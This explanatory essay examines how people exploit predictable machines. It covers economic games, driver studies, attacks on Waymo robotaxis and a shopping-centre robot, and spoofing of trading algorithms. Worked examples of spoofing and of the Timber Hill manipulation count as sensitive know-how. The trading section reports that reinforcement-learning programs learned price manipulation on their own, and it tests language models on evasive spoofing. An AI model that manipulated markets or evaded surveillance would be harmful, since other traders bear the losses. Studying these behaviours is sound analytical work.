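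In all these games, nobody in particular benefits from the machine's winnings, but anyone who pushes in front of a driverless taxi delays its passenger. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) covers experiments, led by Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz, on language models that act on behalf of real people. According to the headline, trust suffered there too, so people may not show a machine ordinary courtesy even when it is acting for someone.

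### How far small games can be trusted

The sums in these games were tiny. In chicken, a player who thought the AI would yield seven times in ten could expect 70 points from pushing and 55 from yielding, a difference of 30 cents. People may be more careless or generous with 30 cents than they would be with 30 dollars.

This objection is weaker than it looks for traffic, because the gains from pushing there are also small. Five seconds are worth less than three cents to someone who values their time at $20 an hour. The objection matters more for machines that negotiate contracts or trade shares, because the gains from pushing them could be thousands of times larger and guilt might deter people less.

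A more serious problem is that nobody can be hurt in an online game. The games therefore measure only people's willingness to exploit a machine, and people may never act on that willingness where a mistake could kill them.

Many participants also declined to take advantage. In the game of chicken, anyone who thought the AI more likely than not to yield would have earned more on average by pushing, yet 57% of those who predicted that it would yield gave way themselves. Some may have yielded out of decency and others out of caution, since yielding guaranteed at least 20 points. Pushing was also common against humans, with 31% of participants pushing against a human and 44% against the AI. On these figures, replacing a human with a machine adds about 13 pushes per 100 encounters.

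The machine in the chicken experiment was also less deferential than the machines this argument is about. It yielded about as often as people do, and participants did not know for certain that it would yield. A machine known to yield every time would probably do worse. Machines did badly in the two closest laboratory cases: the Trust game, where the second player knows that the AI has already cooperated, and the work of Wang and colleagues, whose agents cooperated consistently.

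### Drivers in surveys and simulators

Research on driving has less of this control, but its scenarios are closer to real traffic. *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) summarises several surveys, including *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu et al., 2020), which asked 998 people in China and South Korea how likely they were to perform eleven aggressive manoeuvres. Half the scenarios involved a human driver and half an automated vehicle, and each participant saw only one kind. Participants reported a greater intention to bully the automated vehicle than the human driver.

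The survey defined bullying broadly, as any improper behaviour meant to damage or impede another vehicle. One item asked about overtaking a slow car on the wrong side, so some of the aggression may reflect impatience more than a calculation that the car will yield. People's general attitude to automated vehicles barely predicted their answers, so a campaign to make the public like these cars might do little to stop bullying.

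A follow-up survey of 956 people supports the idea that bullying a machine feels less wrong. Participants watched a driver brake abruptly in front of another car, and judged this less harshly when reminded in the questions that the other car was automated. Liu reports no difference between automated and human-driven cars on ordinary politeness, such as keeping a reasonable distance. One proposed explanation is that people treat the two differently only when the automated car is involved in something unpleasant.

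In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) observed how people drove instead of surveying them about what they would do. Seventeen people in a driving simulator waited at stop signs for a gap in the traffic. The only usable gap was small enough that the car behind it would have to brake. The researchers told drivers that the automated cars were programmed defensively to avoid collisions, but every car in the simulation behaved identically.

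| | Merged in front of a human driver | Merged in front of an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 34.1% | 27.1% |
| Time limit, with a reward for meeting it | 69.4% | 89.0% |

Under time pressure, drivers pushed in front of the automated cars far more often. Without time pressure, they were if anything slightly more careful around the automated cars. This fits the theory that people push only when they gain something by going first. It also shows the danger of a false reputation for caution, since these drivers relied on the cars being cautious when they were not. However, the evidence is thin, because the statistical test treats 168 merging decisions as independent although only 17 people made them, and because the drivers were in a simulator, where nobody can be injured.

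Some evidence comes from a field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), cited by Liu, with a car that only appeared to drive itself. Other drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and left less room after overtaking it. But smaller gaps are not always a sign of exploitation. In the simulator study *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles* (2022), people accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars that drove aggressively and that they could not recognise as automated, so they can hardly have been relying on a reputation for deference.

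Distrust can make people more willing to yield to a machine on the road, as the chicken payoffs imply. In *Cyclists’ intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* (2020), cyclists watched animated encounters with automated cars in which the cyclist had the right of way. Those who had first seen a negative video about such cars yielded more often than those who had seen a positive one, and participants who trusted the cars' abilities less were more inclined to slow down. Reassuring the public that the cars are safe could therefore make people bolder around them.

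### When a machine removes the risk of a crash

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, changed how much danger drivers faced. Working over the internet, 150 pairs of people steered small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane track. A driver who left the road to make way lost three quarters of their speed and, as a result, part of a bonus of up to $1.50 per round. Most pairs played ten rounds under the same conditions, so they could take turns giving way.

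Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped them once before an obstacle, and others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment. With automatic steering, two drivers who both went straight no longer crashed head-on. Going straight also became at least as good as giving way, whatever the other driver did.

When drivers had full control and could not exchange messages, one gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. With automatic steering, this fell to 4.7%, and no pair took turns. Drivers kept going straight and let the machine swerve. This supports the theory's central mechanism, that people yield partly because they fear a crash and largely stop yielding when a machine removes that fear. However, both drivers were human, so the experiment did not test how people treat a deferential machine.

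Automatic braking had the opposite effect. In 48.6% of rounds, one driver gave way, apparently because slower cars gave both drivers time to work out what to do. Making a machine safer therefore does not always make people more selfish. After braking, the cars still faced each other and someone had to move aside. A driverless taxi that stops for a pedestrian leaves the pedestrian's path clear, so in this respect it is more like the car that swerves.

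The selfish drivers benefited. Among pairs who could exchange short messages, those with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without it, and crashed less often, but they lost the habit of taking turns. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 120 pairs, using both real and virtual cars. Real cars encouraged people to cooperate, but automatic steering outweighed this effect and again made them more self-interested.

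In a further test with 15 pairs, Shirado and colleagues switched automatic steering off after five rounds. The risk of a crash returned, but drivers did not give way significantly more often in the next five rounds. If the same happens on real roads, people who get used to machines that avoid every collision may also become less willing to yield to one another.

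## What has happened to cautious robotaxis and robots in public?

In the experiments, people could gain only a little money or time by pushing a machine. On the street, people have also stopped driverless cars to reach the passenger, protest against the company or smash the windows. Some of them relied on the car yielding, but others might have attacked it however it drove.

### Drivers who want to go first

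Riley Rojas, who lives in Austin, says in a TikTok video that she loves meeting Waymos at stop signs because she can go first even when it isn't her turn, knowing the car will stop. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* also quotes people online who think Waymos there have become more aggressive and run stop signs themselves, so her trick may be getting riskier.

Any sensible driver avoids hitting a car that is already crossing, and Rojas relies on the Waymo to do the same. The Waymo's passenger can't stop Rojas from going first and may not notice. The Waymo crosses a few seconds later, and nobody reports the incident.

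In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared how closely human drivers cut in front of Waymo's cars and human-driven cars, using recordings the Waymos had made of the traffic around them. In 25,906 scenes of about nine seconds each, they found 706 lane changes into the space ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. The difference barely shrank when they compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

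Drivers were less likely to leave a gap of under 5 metres with a Waymo (9.1% of cases) than with a human-driven car (14.4%). The Waymo's shorter median comes from gaps of 5 to 10 metres, which are tight but not reckless.

This is the pattern one would expect if drivers count on a Waymo to brake, but it has a duller explanation too. Cars that cut in front of a Waymo were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for the human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues take the larger difference as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them. But these drivers may simply have been overtaking a slow car, and a driver who is pulling away can safely accept a shorter gap. Matching the speed of the car behind does not remove this problem, because what matters is the difference between the two speeds. (One passage in the paper has the Waymo as the faster car, which does not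 fit its own medians.)

The researchers concede that they cannot observe what drivers intend, and that Waymos may make short gaps possible by leaving plenty of room ahead. They also cite an earlier study of ordinary traffic in which the median gap was about 8 metres, close to the figure for the Waymo. The data set dates from 2021, when few drivers had had much chance to learn how a Waymo behaves. The effect could be larger today, or something other than learning could have caused it.

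### People who want to reach the passenger

Two men blocked a Waymo in San Francisco in 2024 because they wanted the passenger's phone number. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in the city, one of them stood in front of the car at a red light, left, and came back with the other. The car would not drive at them. The passenger, who gave her name as Amina V., repeatedly asked them to move while the car's screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. The men left after a few minutes, but the car didn't move until she pressed a support button. Waymo's staff asked whether she needed the police, which she didn't, and gave her a free ride.

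Amina told The Washington Post (*Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted*) that the support operator had already seen the men through the car's cameras but could do little about them. A passenger or a support agent can make a Waymo pull over or change its destination, but support staff cannot choose its route. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that passengers cannot order it to break traffic rules or drive at someone in self-defence.

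A human taxi driver would not have run the men over either, but could have reversed, steered round them, honked or got out to argue, and the men could not have been sure how patient the driver was. Amina's problem was therefore partly that the Waymo would not hit people and partly that she had no driver who could try something else.

Other passengers described different problems to The Washington Post. Late one night, a man tried to get into Elliot's Waymo at a red light and flashed what looked like a knife, then walked away when Elliot shouted at him. The car had stayed where it was because of the light, which a frightened human driver might have run. Stephanie and her sister were riding home in a Waymo when several young men in another car followed them, honking and shouting. Nobody blocked the Waymo, so deference wasn't the problem, but Stephanie didn't know how to change its route, and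 it kept driving towards her house with the men behind it. They gave up when the Waymo was a minute from the house.

### People who want to stop or damage the car

In July 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel published a video showing how to disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group wanted to stop Waymo and Cruise from expanding in San Francisco, which regulators were about to vote on. It said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. The fire department had similar complaints, and its chief had logged 66 incidents in just over a year, including some in which cars ran over hoses or drove into active fire scenes.

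The cone works because the car stays still when there is an object on it that it can't identify, and there is no driver to remove it. The activists told people to "make sure the car is empty", so they apparently meant to inconvenience the companies and not the passengers. Cruise said the cones had little effect on its fleet (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). It ended its commercial service in the city later that year because of a collision with a pedestrian rather than the cones.

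People have also exploited this caution when passengers were inside. In February 2024, Pena (2024), in *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*, interviewed a man whose ride with his husband turned to panic when someone outside tried to cover the car's sensors. Some people do it for fun. In Golden Gate Park, a group of laughing cyclists held up a Waymo carrying a Washington Post reporter by weaving in front of it.

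The attacks reported in 2026 were more frightening. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* records that on 9 May two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at a junction in San Francisco's Marina District. One of them grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson asked remote support to move the car, but they declined. He was stuck for about ten minutes, could not sound the horn, and thought the men would kill him. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

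Watson got little help afterwards. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) reports that the police classed the attack as "malicious mischief" and that Waymo refused to give Watson its footage. The police could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, which owned the damaged car, wanted to press charges. If such cases usually go this way, attackers have little reason to fear a robotaxi's cameras.

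In another attack, a man hammered on the windows of a Waymo carrying a passenger named Fulop. Fulop thinks the man would have broken through if he had kept to one window instead of alternating. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) attributes the danger to a rule that stops the car from moving when a person is nearby.

These attackers seem to have wanted to damage a machine or frighten whoever was in it, and they could have wanted either without thinking about who yields at junctions. But they needed the car to stay where it was. A human driver whose windscreen was breaking would probably have driven off, even at some risk to the man holding the bumper. So even when an attack begins out of hostility, the car's deference may explain why it lasts ten minutes.

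Prosecutors sometimes charge people who attack robotaxis. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man over a series of attacks on Waymos in 2025. In one of them, according to the charges, he stamped on the windscreen of an occupied car about five times and then jumped on it with both feet until it caved in.

Deference explains even less of the hostility when the car is empty. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown destroyed an empty Waymo, which ended up in flames, while onlookers cheered. Nobody there was trying to get anywhere sooner or to reach a passenger. Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* reports no injuries.

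### Children and a robot in a shopping centre

The clearest case of a robot that yields comes from a study presented in 2015 by Dražen Brščić and colleagues, who sent a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2 to patrol a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone blocked its path, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way.

Children soon began to block the robot on purpose, particularly when they were in groups without an adult. Some went on to insult, kick and punch it, and IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* mentions that it was hit on the head with a bottle a couple of times.

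The team used these observations to build a statistical model of when abuse happens. The robot then estimated the risk from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, it headed for a crowd or for someone tall, who was likely to be an adult. Abuse became less frequent in the real shopping centre. However, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) acknowledge in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot had to abandon its task to escape. The method protects the robot by making it yield sooner, so it is not much use when the robot has a task to finish.

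When researchers asked the children why they did it, they most often cited curiosity, enjoyment and pressure from friends, rather than any gain in time or money. In interviews, 74% called the robot human-like and only 13% machine-like, and half believed that what they did was stressful or painful for it. These findings give some reason to doubt that people will stop exploiting machines once the machines seem more human.

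The robot's reaction does appear to matter, though. Nishiwaki and colleagues later had a robot respond to obstructive children in a laboratory with one of three kinds of anger: scolding, a quieter and more sullen anger, or "furious" anger, with a raised voice, faster speech and swinging arms. Only the furious anger reduced how often the children obstructed the robot. This suggests that the children did not want only to provoke a reaction, since the furious robot gave them the strongest one.

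Adults on foot also attack robots. In spring 2026, someone in Philadelphia kicked over an Uber Eats delivery robot, the second such incident there in two weeks. The robot had been in the city for only 18 days (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the public had had very little time to learn its habits. A robot that was more assertive at crossings would have been just as easy to kick over.

### How common is any of this?

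Waymo called incidents like Amina's "exceedingly rare" and said it was providing about 100,000 rides a week in three cities. The incidents may well be rare, since one a week would affect only one ride in 100,000. But Waymo didn't say how many there had been, so nobody outside the company can check.

News coverage is a poor substitute for a count of incidents, because a milder incident can get more coverage than a violent one. The AI Incident Database lists eight news reports for Amina's case (*Incident 854*), but only one for the much more violent attack on Watson. Amina had posted a video that spread widely.

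News coverage also favours the incidents that have least to do with the theory. A crowd that burns a car makes the news, but the public hears about a driver who takes a Waymo's turn at a stop sign only if she posts about it on TikTok. Small pushes like hers are what the game of chicken predicts, and they could be happening thousands of times a day without anyone recording them.

Fleets are also growing quickly. TechSpot reports that Serve Robotics expanded from about 100 delivery robots to roughly 2,000 in a year. With twenty times as many robots, attacks could become much more frequent even if people were no more inclined to attack any one of them.

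A fair count would also need a comparison with human-driven taxis, whose passengers have problems too. Madelline, a restaurant server whose Waymo got stuck behind a road-rage dispute at 2 a.m., told The Washington Post that she still prefers Waymo to Uber and Lyft because some of their drivers make her uncomfortable.

### Yielding, hostility or an empty driver's seat

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, offers two explanations for the harassment that don't depend on how the cars drive. Some people will take advantage of any situation without a driver, and many Americans are tired and afraid of technology that seems to be coming at them from all sides. Her second explanation fits the cone protests and the Chinatown fire well. Her first explains the behavior of the men who wanted a phone number at least as well as the cars' tendency to yield does.

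Robotaxis also get stuck when nobody is bullying them. On 4 July 2026, Waymos stopped in traffic lanes in San Francisco and, according to a letter from the mayor, brought traffic to a standstill after the fireworks. The mayor attributed this to the cars' difficulty handling growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. This is closer to the freezing robot problem in Trautman's original sense than to bullying, so a count of immobilised robotaxis would include both kinds of incident.

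Better data could separate these causes, because they lead to different predictions:

| If people act because... | With a person in the driver's seat and the software still driving | After an update makes the cars firmer | Parked Waymos compared with ordinary parked cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| they expect the car to yield | Little change | Fewer incidents, once people notice | No difference |
| there is no driver to respond | Far fewer incidents | Little change | No difference |
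| they dislike the technology | Little change | Little change | More vandalism of Waymos |

Waymo already has much of what this kind of study would need. It has run its cars with and without a person supervising, and the cars' cameras record what happens around them. It has also been making its cars more assertive, so it could compare how often people cut in or step out in front of them before and after each change, per mile and on the same streets. To compare supervised with unsupervised cars, it would need to mark the supervised ones clearly as driven by software, because people might otherwise take them for ordinary cars and expect them to yield less.

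Records of whether each car was carrying a passenger would also help. Protesters like Safe Street Rebel choose empty cars, harassers need occupied ones, and drivers in a hurry should act the same either way. If most incidents turned out to be brief, at busy junctions, and equally common with and without a passenger, that would be much stronger evidence than alarming videos that people are exploiting the cars' predictable yielding.

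### The crash record

All of this has to be weighed against the crashes that cautious cars avoid. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would typically report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo itself reports 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse, according to The Wall Street Journal.

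The cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 200, or some 136 more. The harassment of a handful of passengers is a small harm compared with that many crashes, unless harassment is much more common than reported.

The comparison depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because until a rule change in 2025 companies had to report even minor scrapes that a private motorist would not. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, from all companies, met that standard. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage.

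The advantage also varies a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where most of the incidents above took place. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The study didn't test whether bullying explains San Francisco's weaker result, and busy streets could produce the same difference.

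Yielding causes some crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counts six crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle, compared with 24 in which the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a light. The same review describes an SUV that cut off a Waymo, waited for it to stop, and reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose.

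It is harder to work out how much of the safety record comes from yielding. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers, but many of those crashes involve hitting something like a pole, where yielding plays no part. Attention and sobriety probably explain much of that reduction, and a more assertive car would keep both. The 68% figure for conflicts with other people, where assertiveness would make a difference, mostly reflects driving from before Waymo made its cars more assertive.

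## What do manipulated trading algorithms show?

Financial markets provide clearer evidence than robotaxis do that people exploit machines whose reactions they can predict. When somebody stops a robotaxi, it is hard to tell whether they do it because the car yields or because they dislike it. In markets, the motive is usually money, and the exchange records every order.

### How a spoof works

An exchange's *order book* lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose a trading algorithm offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell it at $10.04, earning four cents whenever it does both. When sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders, the price is often about to fall, so the algorithm lowers both its prices.

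*Spoofing* means placing orders one intends to cancel, in order to mislead traders who react to them. Suppose a trading algorithm is offering to buy shares at $10.00 and sell them at $10.04. A spoofer places a genuine order to buy 500 shares at $10.01, then a false order to sell 20,000 at $10.06. The false order is unlikely to be filled while the algorithm is selling for less. The algorithm reacts to the apparent rush of sellers by lowering both its prices three cents, to $9.97 and $10.01. The spoofer's genuine order is then filled at $10.01, three cents below the algorithm's earlier selling price, and the spoofer cancels the false order.

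Once the algorithm returns to its old prices, the spoofer can reverse the trick. A large false buy order raises the algorithm's buying price to $10.03, and the spoofer sells the 500 shares at that price. The round trip earns two cents a share, or $10 in all, whereas without the false orders it would have lost four cents a share. Ten dollars isn't much, but a program can repeat the trick all day. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates an alleged spoof that took 0.6 seconds.

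### The Timber Hill case

Traders can exploit an algorithm without placing false orders if it also overreacts to real ones. In 2007, the broker Timber Hill ran a robot that offered to buy and sell thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. Two Norwegian day traders independently noticed that the robot raised both its buying and selling prices after every purchase, no matter how small. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. This wasn't hard to discover. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age.

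The Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes how they used the flaw. The table follows the judgment's account, with invented prices in kroner and a robot that moves its prices by half a krone after each trade.

| What the trader does | Cash in or out | Robot's new prices (buys at / sells at) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 100.00 / 100.50 |
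| Buys 1,000 shares at 100.50 | −100,500 | 100.50 / 101.00 |
| Buys 50 shares four times, at 101.00, 101.50, 102.00 and 102.50 | −20,350 | 102.50 / 103.00 |
| Sells 600 shares at 102.50 | +61,500 | 102.00 / 102.50 |
| Sells 600 shares at 102.00 | +61,200 | 101.50 / 102.00 |

The trader ends with no shares and a profit of 1,850 kroner. The profit depends mainly on the four small purchases, because each raises the price as much as the purchase of 1,000 shares did. If the robot had moved its prices in proportion to trade size, the trader would have lost about 170 kroner on the same sequence.

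The traders also did this in reverse, selling in small lots to push the price down before buying back. They had to finish within a few minutes, and the method worked only because so few others were trading these shares. Some attempts lost money, but over the 72 episodes in the indictment the traders made a combined profit of about 400,000 kroner before fees. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares.

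An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated 270,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two.

### Why the court acquitted them

All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on manipulation, because the small purchases signalled demand that did not exist and produced an artificial price. But the majority thought the wording covered more than lawmakers had meant to punish, and looked for reasons to treat this case as an exception.

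The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) found that the men had traded openly and given no incorrect information, and that their sums were too small to do the wider market much harm. They had also led Timber Hill to drop a bad pricing rule. Expert witnesses said that the market generally accepted such trading. In its English summary, the court states that the men "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market".

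The majority's other reason is more relevant to predictable machines. A firm may sensibly choose a cheap robot with a known weakness and accept occasional losses, because a better robot could cost more than those losses. The majority was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern that such a firm had programmed in advance.

The dissenting judges replied that the men had created a false price purely to profit from it. They also rejected the comparison with beating a poor human trader, since a person would soon notice the losses and stop. The robot carried on for months because the people responsible for it hadn't noticed. This seems true of machines, and of any software that keeps the same policy until somebody updates it. It is less clear why the other investors should have to make up for the owner's inattention.

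The ruling is narrow. The prosecutor's slides on the case, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), raise the question of whether people are now free to manipulate the market when their counterparty is a robot. The majority did not go that far. It admitted doubt and relied partly on how small the traders were.

### The trader who went to prison

Michael Coscia's trading program placed small orders on one side of commodity markets and much larger ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones once the price had moved. The program's designer testified that Coscia had wanted it to act "like a decoy", according to *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017), the law firm Willkie's summary of the appeal. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) affirmed his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his 36-month prison sentence. There was evidence that his orders had tricked other firms'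 algorithms and that traders had left the market because of him.

American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can accept it. This intention distinguishes spoofers from honest traders, who also cancel orders. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that an order is lawful if the trader would cancel it in some circumstances but intends it to be filled in others. Coscia's program cancelled the large orders whenever someone might accept them.

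The Norwegian traders Larsen and Veiby would not have met this definition, since they were willing to complete every trade in their scheme and could lose money on it. Unlike Coscia, who made offers he did not intend to fulfill, they accepted real offers from Timber Hill's robot.

The two cases don't fully support this distinction. According to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation by an investigator at the exchange, the trial court that convicted the Norwegians found that the sole purpose of the small trades was to provoke a reaction from the robot, and that the trades also misled the rest of the market. The cases also fell under different countries' statutes, so some of the difference in outcome is unrelated to the conduct.

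### Who loses when somebody spoofs

Court cases show that spoofing can work, but not how it affects everyone else in the market. Researchers have studied those effects with simulations, which let them run the same market with and without a spoofer.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues compared simulated traders who ignore the order book with others who use it to predict which prices other traders will accept. When no one was spoofing, the traders who used the book usually did better and helped prices settle closer to the asset's underlying value. But a simple spoofing strategy could mislead them and move the price.

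The researchers then let the traders choose their strategies again to account for the spoofer's presence. Fewer used the order book, but some still did, so the spoofer could still mislead them. The book remained useful to those traders even though it was sometimes false. Occasional exploitation is therefore not enough to show that a machine should stop responding, which is close to the Norwegian majority's point about cheap robots.

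*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) examined which traders lose money to spoofing. Its simulated market had 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. Over 1,160 simulated trading days, spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a point. The other traders, who did not respond to the order book, gained slightly, presumably because the fast traders could no longer profit at their expense.

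### Software that finds the trick by itself

Coscia, Larsen and Veiby all understood what they were doing, but a learning program can arrive at the same behaviour by trial and error. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program and used its activity to train a second program to recognise spoofing. He then replaced the spoofer with a program designed to maximise its profit, which learned spoofing as its best strategy. When he used the recogniser to steer this trader away from spoofing, it still made a profit, but less than it would have by spoofing.

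Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a program in a simulated market with a weakness much like Timber Hill's. Price changes were proportional to trade size raised to the power of 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moved the price only about 26% further. With a power of zero, every trade would move the price equally, as with the Norwegian robot. One profitable plan in such a market is to buy in many small trades and sell in a few large ones. Nobody told the program how prices reacted to trades, but it found profitable manipulations when prices were moderately volatile. It and the other methods tested failed when prices were very volatile, because random movements hid the reactions it needed to learn.

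A law based on intent is hard to apply when a program learns to spoof without anyone wanting it to. Byrd points out that the American regulator does not count reckless trading as spoofing, so such a program might break no rule.

Language models have behaved better in the one recent test of this kind. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1,680 simulated trading sessions. The only suspicious trades were accidents in which a model bought from itself. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing schedule that would evade surveillance, it refused in all 240 rounds. But the models did ordinary trading tasks, without the long training for profit that produced the manipulation in the other two studies.

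### Defences and what they cost

In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018), Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman simulated an exchange that hid the best one, two or four prices on each side of the order book. Other traders could not see false orders placed near the current price, so a spoofer had to place them further away. This greatly reduced the spoofer's effect on prices. Spoofers could probe for the hidden prices, but the cost and risk exceeded the gain.

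Honest traders can't see the hidden orders either. With one or two prices hidden, most traders who learned from the order book kept doing so, but with four hidden their numbers could fall drastically, and traders as a whole earned less. Hiding prices did more good than harm in markets with moderate shocks, but not in every market. Concealment on the road, such as disguising the fact that a car is driverless, hides the machine's identity rather than the information it reacts to.

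A trading firm can also limit how far its algorithm reacts to displayed orders. In the spoofing example, the algorithm moved its prices by three cents and the spoofer's round trip earned two cents a share. If it moves them by *s* cents, the round trip earns 2*s* − 4 cents, so a cap of two cents removes the profit. But someone who wanted to buy shares anyway could still save two cents a share by spoofing. The cap also limits how far the algorithm reacts to real sellers. If the price is about to fall by five cents, an algorithm that has lowered its buying price by only two will pay three cents too much for each share.

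Real reactions may be smaller than the example suggests. Nandi and colleagues estimated them from one day of Nasdaq trading in 2012. Scaled to the example's four-cent gap between buying and selling prices, their estimates link a completely one-sided order book to a move of about one cent in Microsoft's share price over the next second, and almost no move in Apple's. These are averages, though, and spoofers can look for the algorithms that react most. They can also look for quiet markets. *The Effect of Liquidity* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that spoofing was much less profitable where trading was heavy.

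Exchanges and brokers can instead limit what each trader displays. Nandi and colleagues note that a limit on single orders is easy to evade, since a trader who cannot place one order for 60 units can place six orders for ten units each. A cap on the total prevents this, but how much it reduces the gain from moving prices depends on which orders other traders react to. The full set of controls also cut the amount Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%, though most of the rejected orders broke a rule against quoting at too many prices, not the cap.

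Spoofing is difficult to detect because it looks so much like ordinary trading. According to Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, traders cancel 95% of the limit orders they place on Nasdaq, half of them in less than a second. An order's effect on prices doesn't show what the trader intended, either. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated that 31% of large orders in their cryptocurrency data could have spoofed the market, whether or not their owners meant them to. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector that caught all 2,400 evasive schedules in their test, but it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate trader's sessions.

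Penalties have the same problem. A fee for every cancelled order would make spoofing more expensive without requiring proof of intent, but it would also charge honest traders for updating their prices. If they then displayed fewer orders, other traders would have less information. Fines and prison sentences apply only to people a court convicts, so they spare honest traders that cost if investigators can tell honest traders from spoofers.

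### Fooling a machine and making it yield

None of these algorithms yielded for safety reasons. Timber Hill's robot raised its prices to make money, and nobody would have been hurt if it hadn't. It was not in a game of chicken either, because keeping its prices unchanged would not have led to disaster for both sides.

A spoofed trading algorithm also differs from a driverless car in that it acts on false information. It reacts to sellers who do not exist, and would do better if it could recognise the spoof and ignore it. A driverless car that stops for a man in the road has correctly detected him, and driving on would hurt him. Even if it could identify bullies perfectly, it still could not safely drive on. The Norwegian case is somewhat closer to that of the car, because Larsen and Veiby lied to nobody and merely triggered a rule they had worked out. But Timber Hill could fix that rule at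 no risk to anyone, whereas a car's designers cannot simply stop it from braking.

The trading cases therefore support only one step of the argument, that people can learn a machine's predictable reactions and exploit them for gain. They don't show how many people would do so, because day traders, unlike most pedestrians, look for such patterns for a living.

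## Do restrained language-model agents lose to aggressive opponents?

The Norwegian day traders beat a robot that followed one fixed pricing rule. A language model is harder to predict, because it can bargain, threaten and change course. But if companies' training of these models to be helpful and avoid harm makes them hold back under pressure, the people they act for could lose out. Researchers have looked for this effect in repeated games, simulated crises and small markets, mostly by having models play each other.

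### Repeated games that may end at any moment

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each per round, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, and the models knew this probability. Matches averaged about nine rounds when it was 10% and barely more than one when it was 75%.

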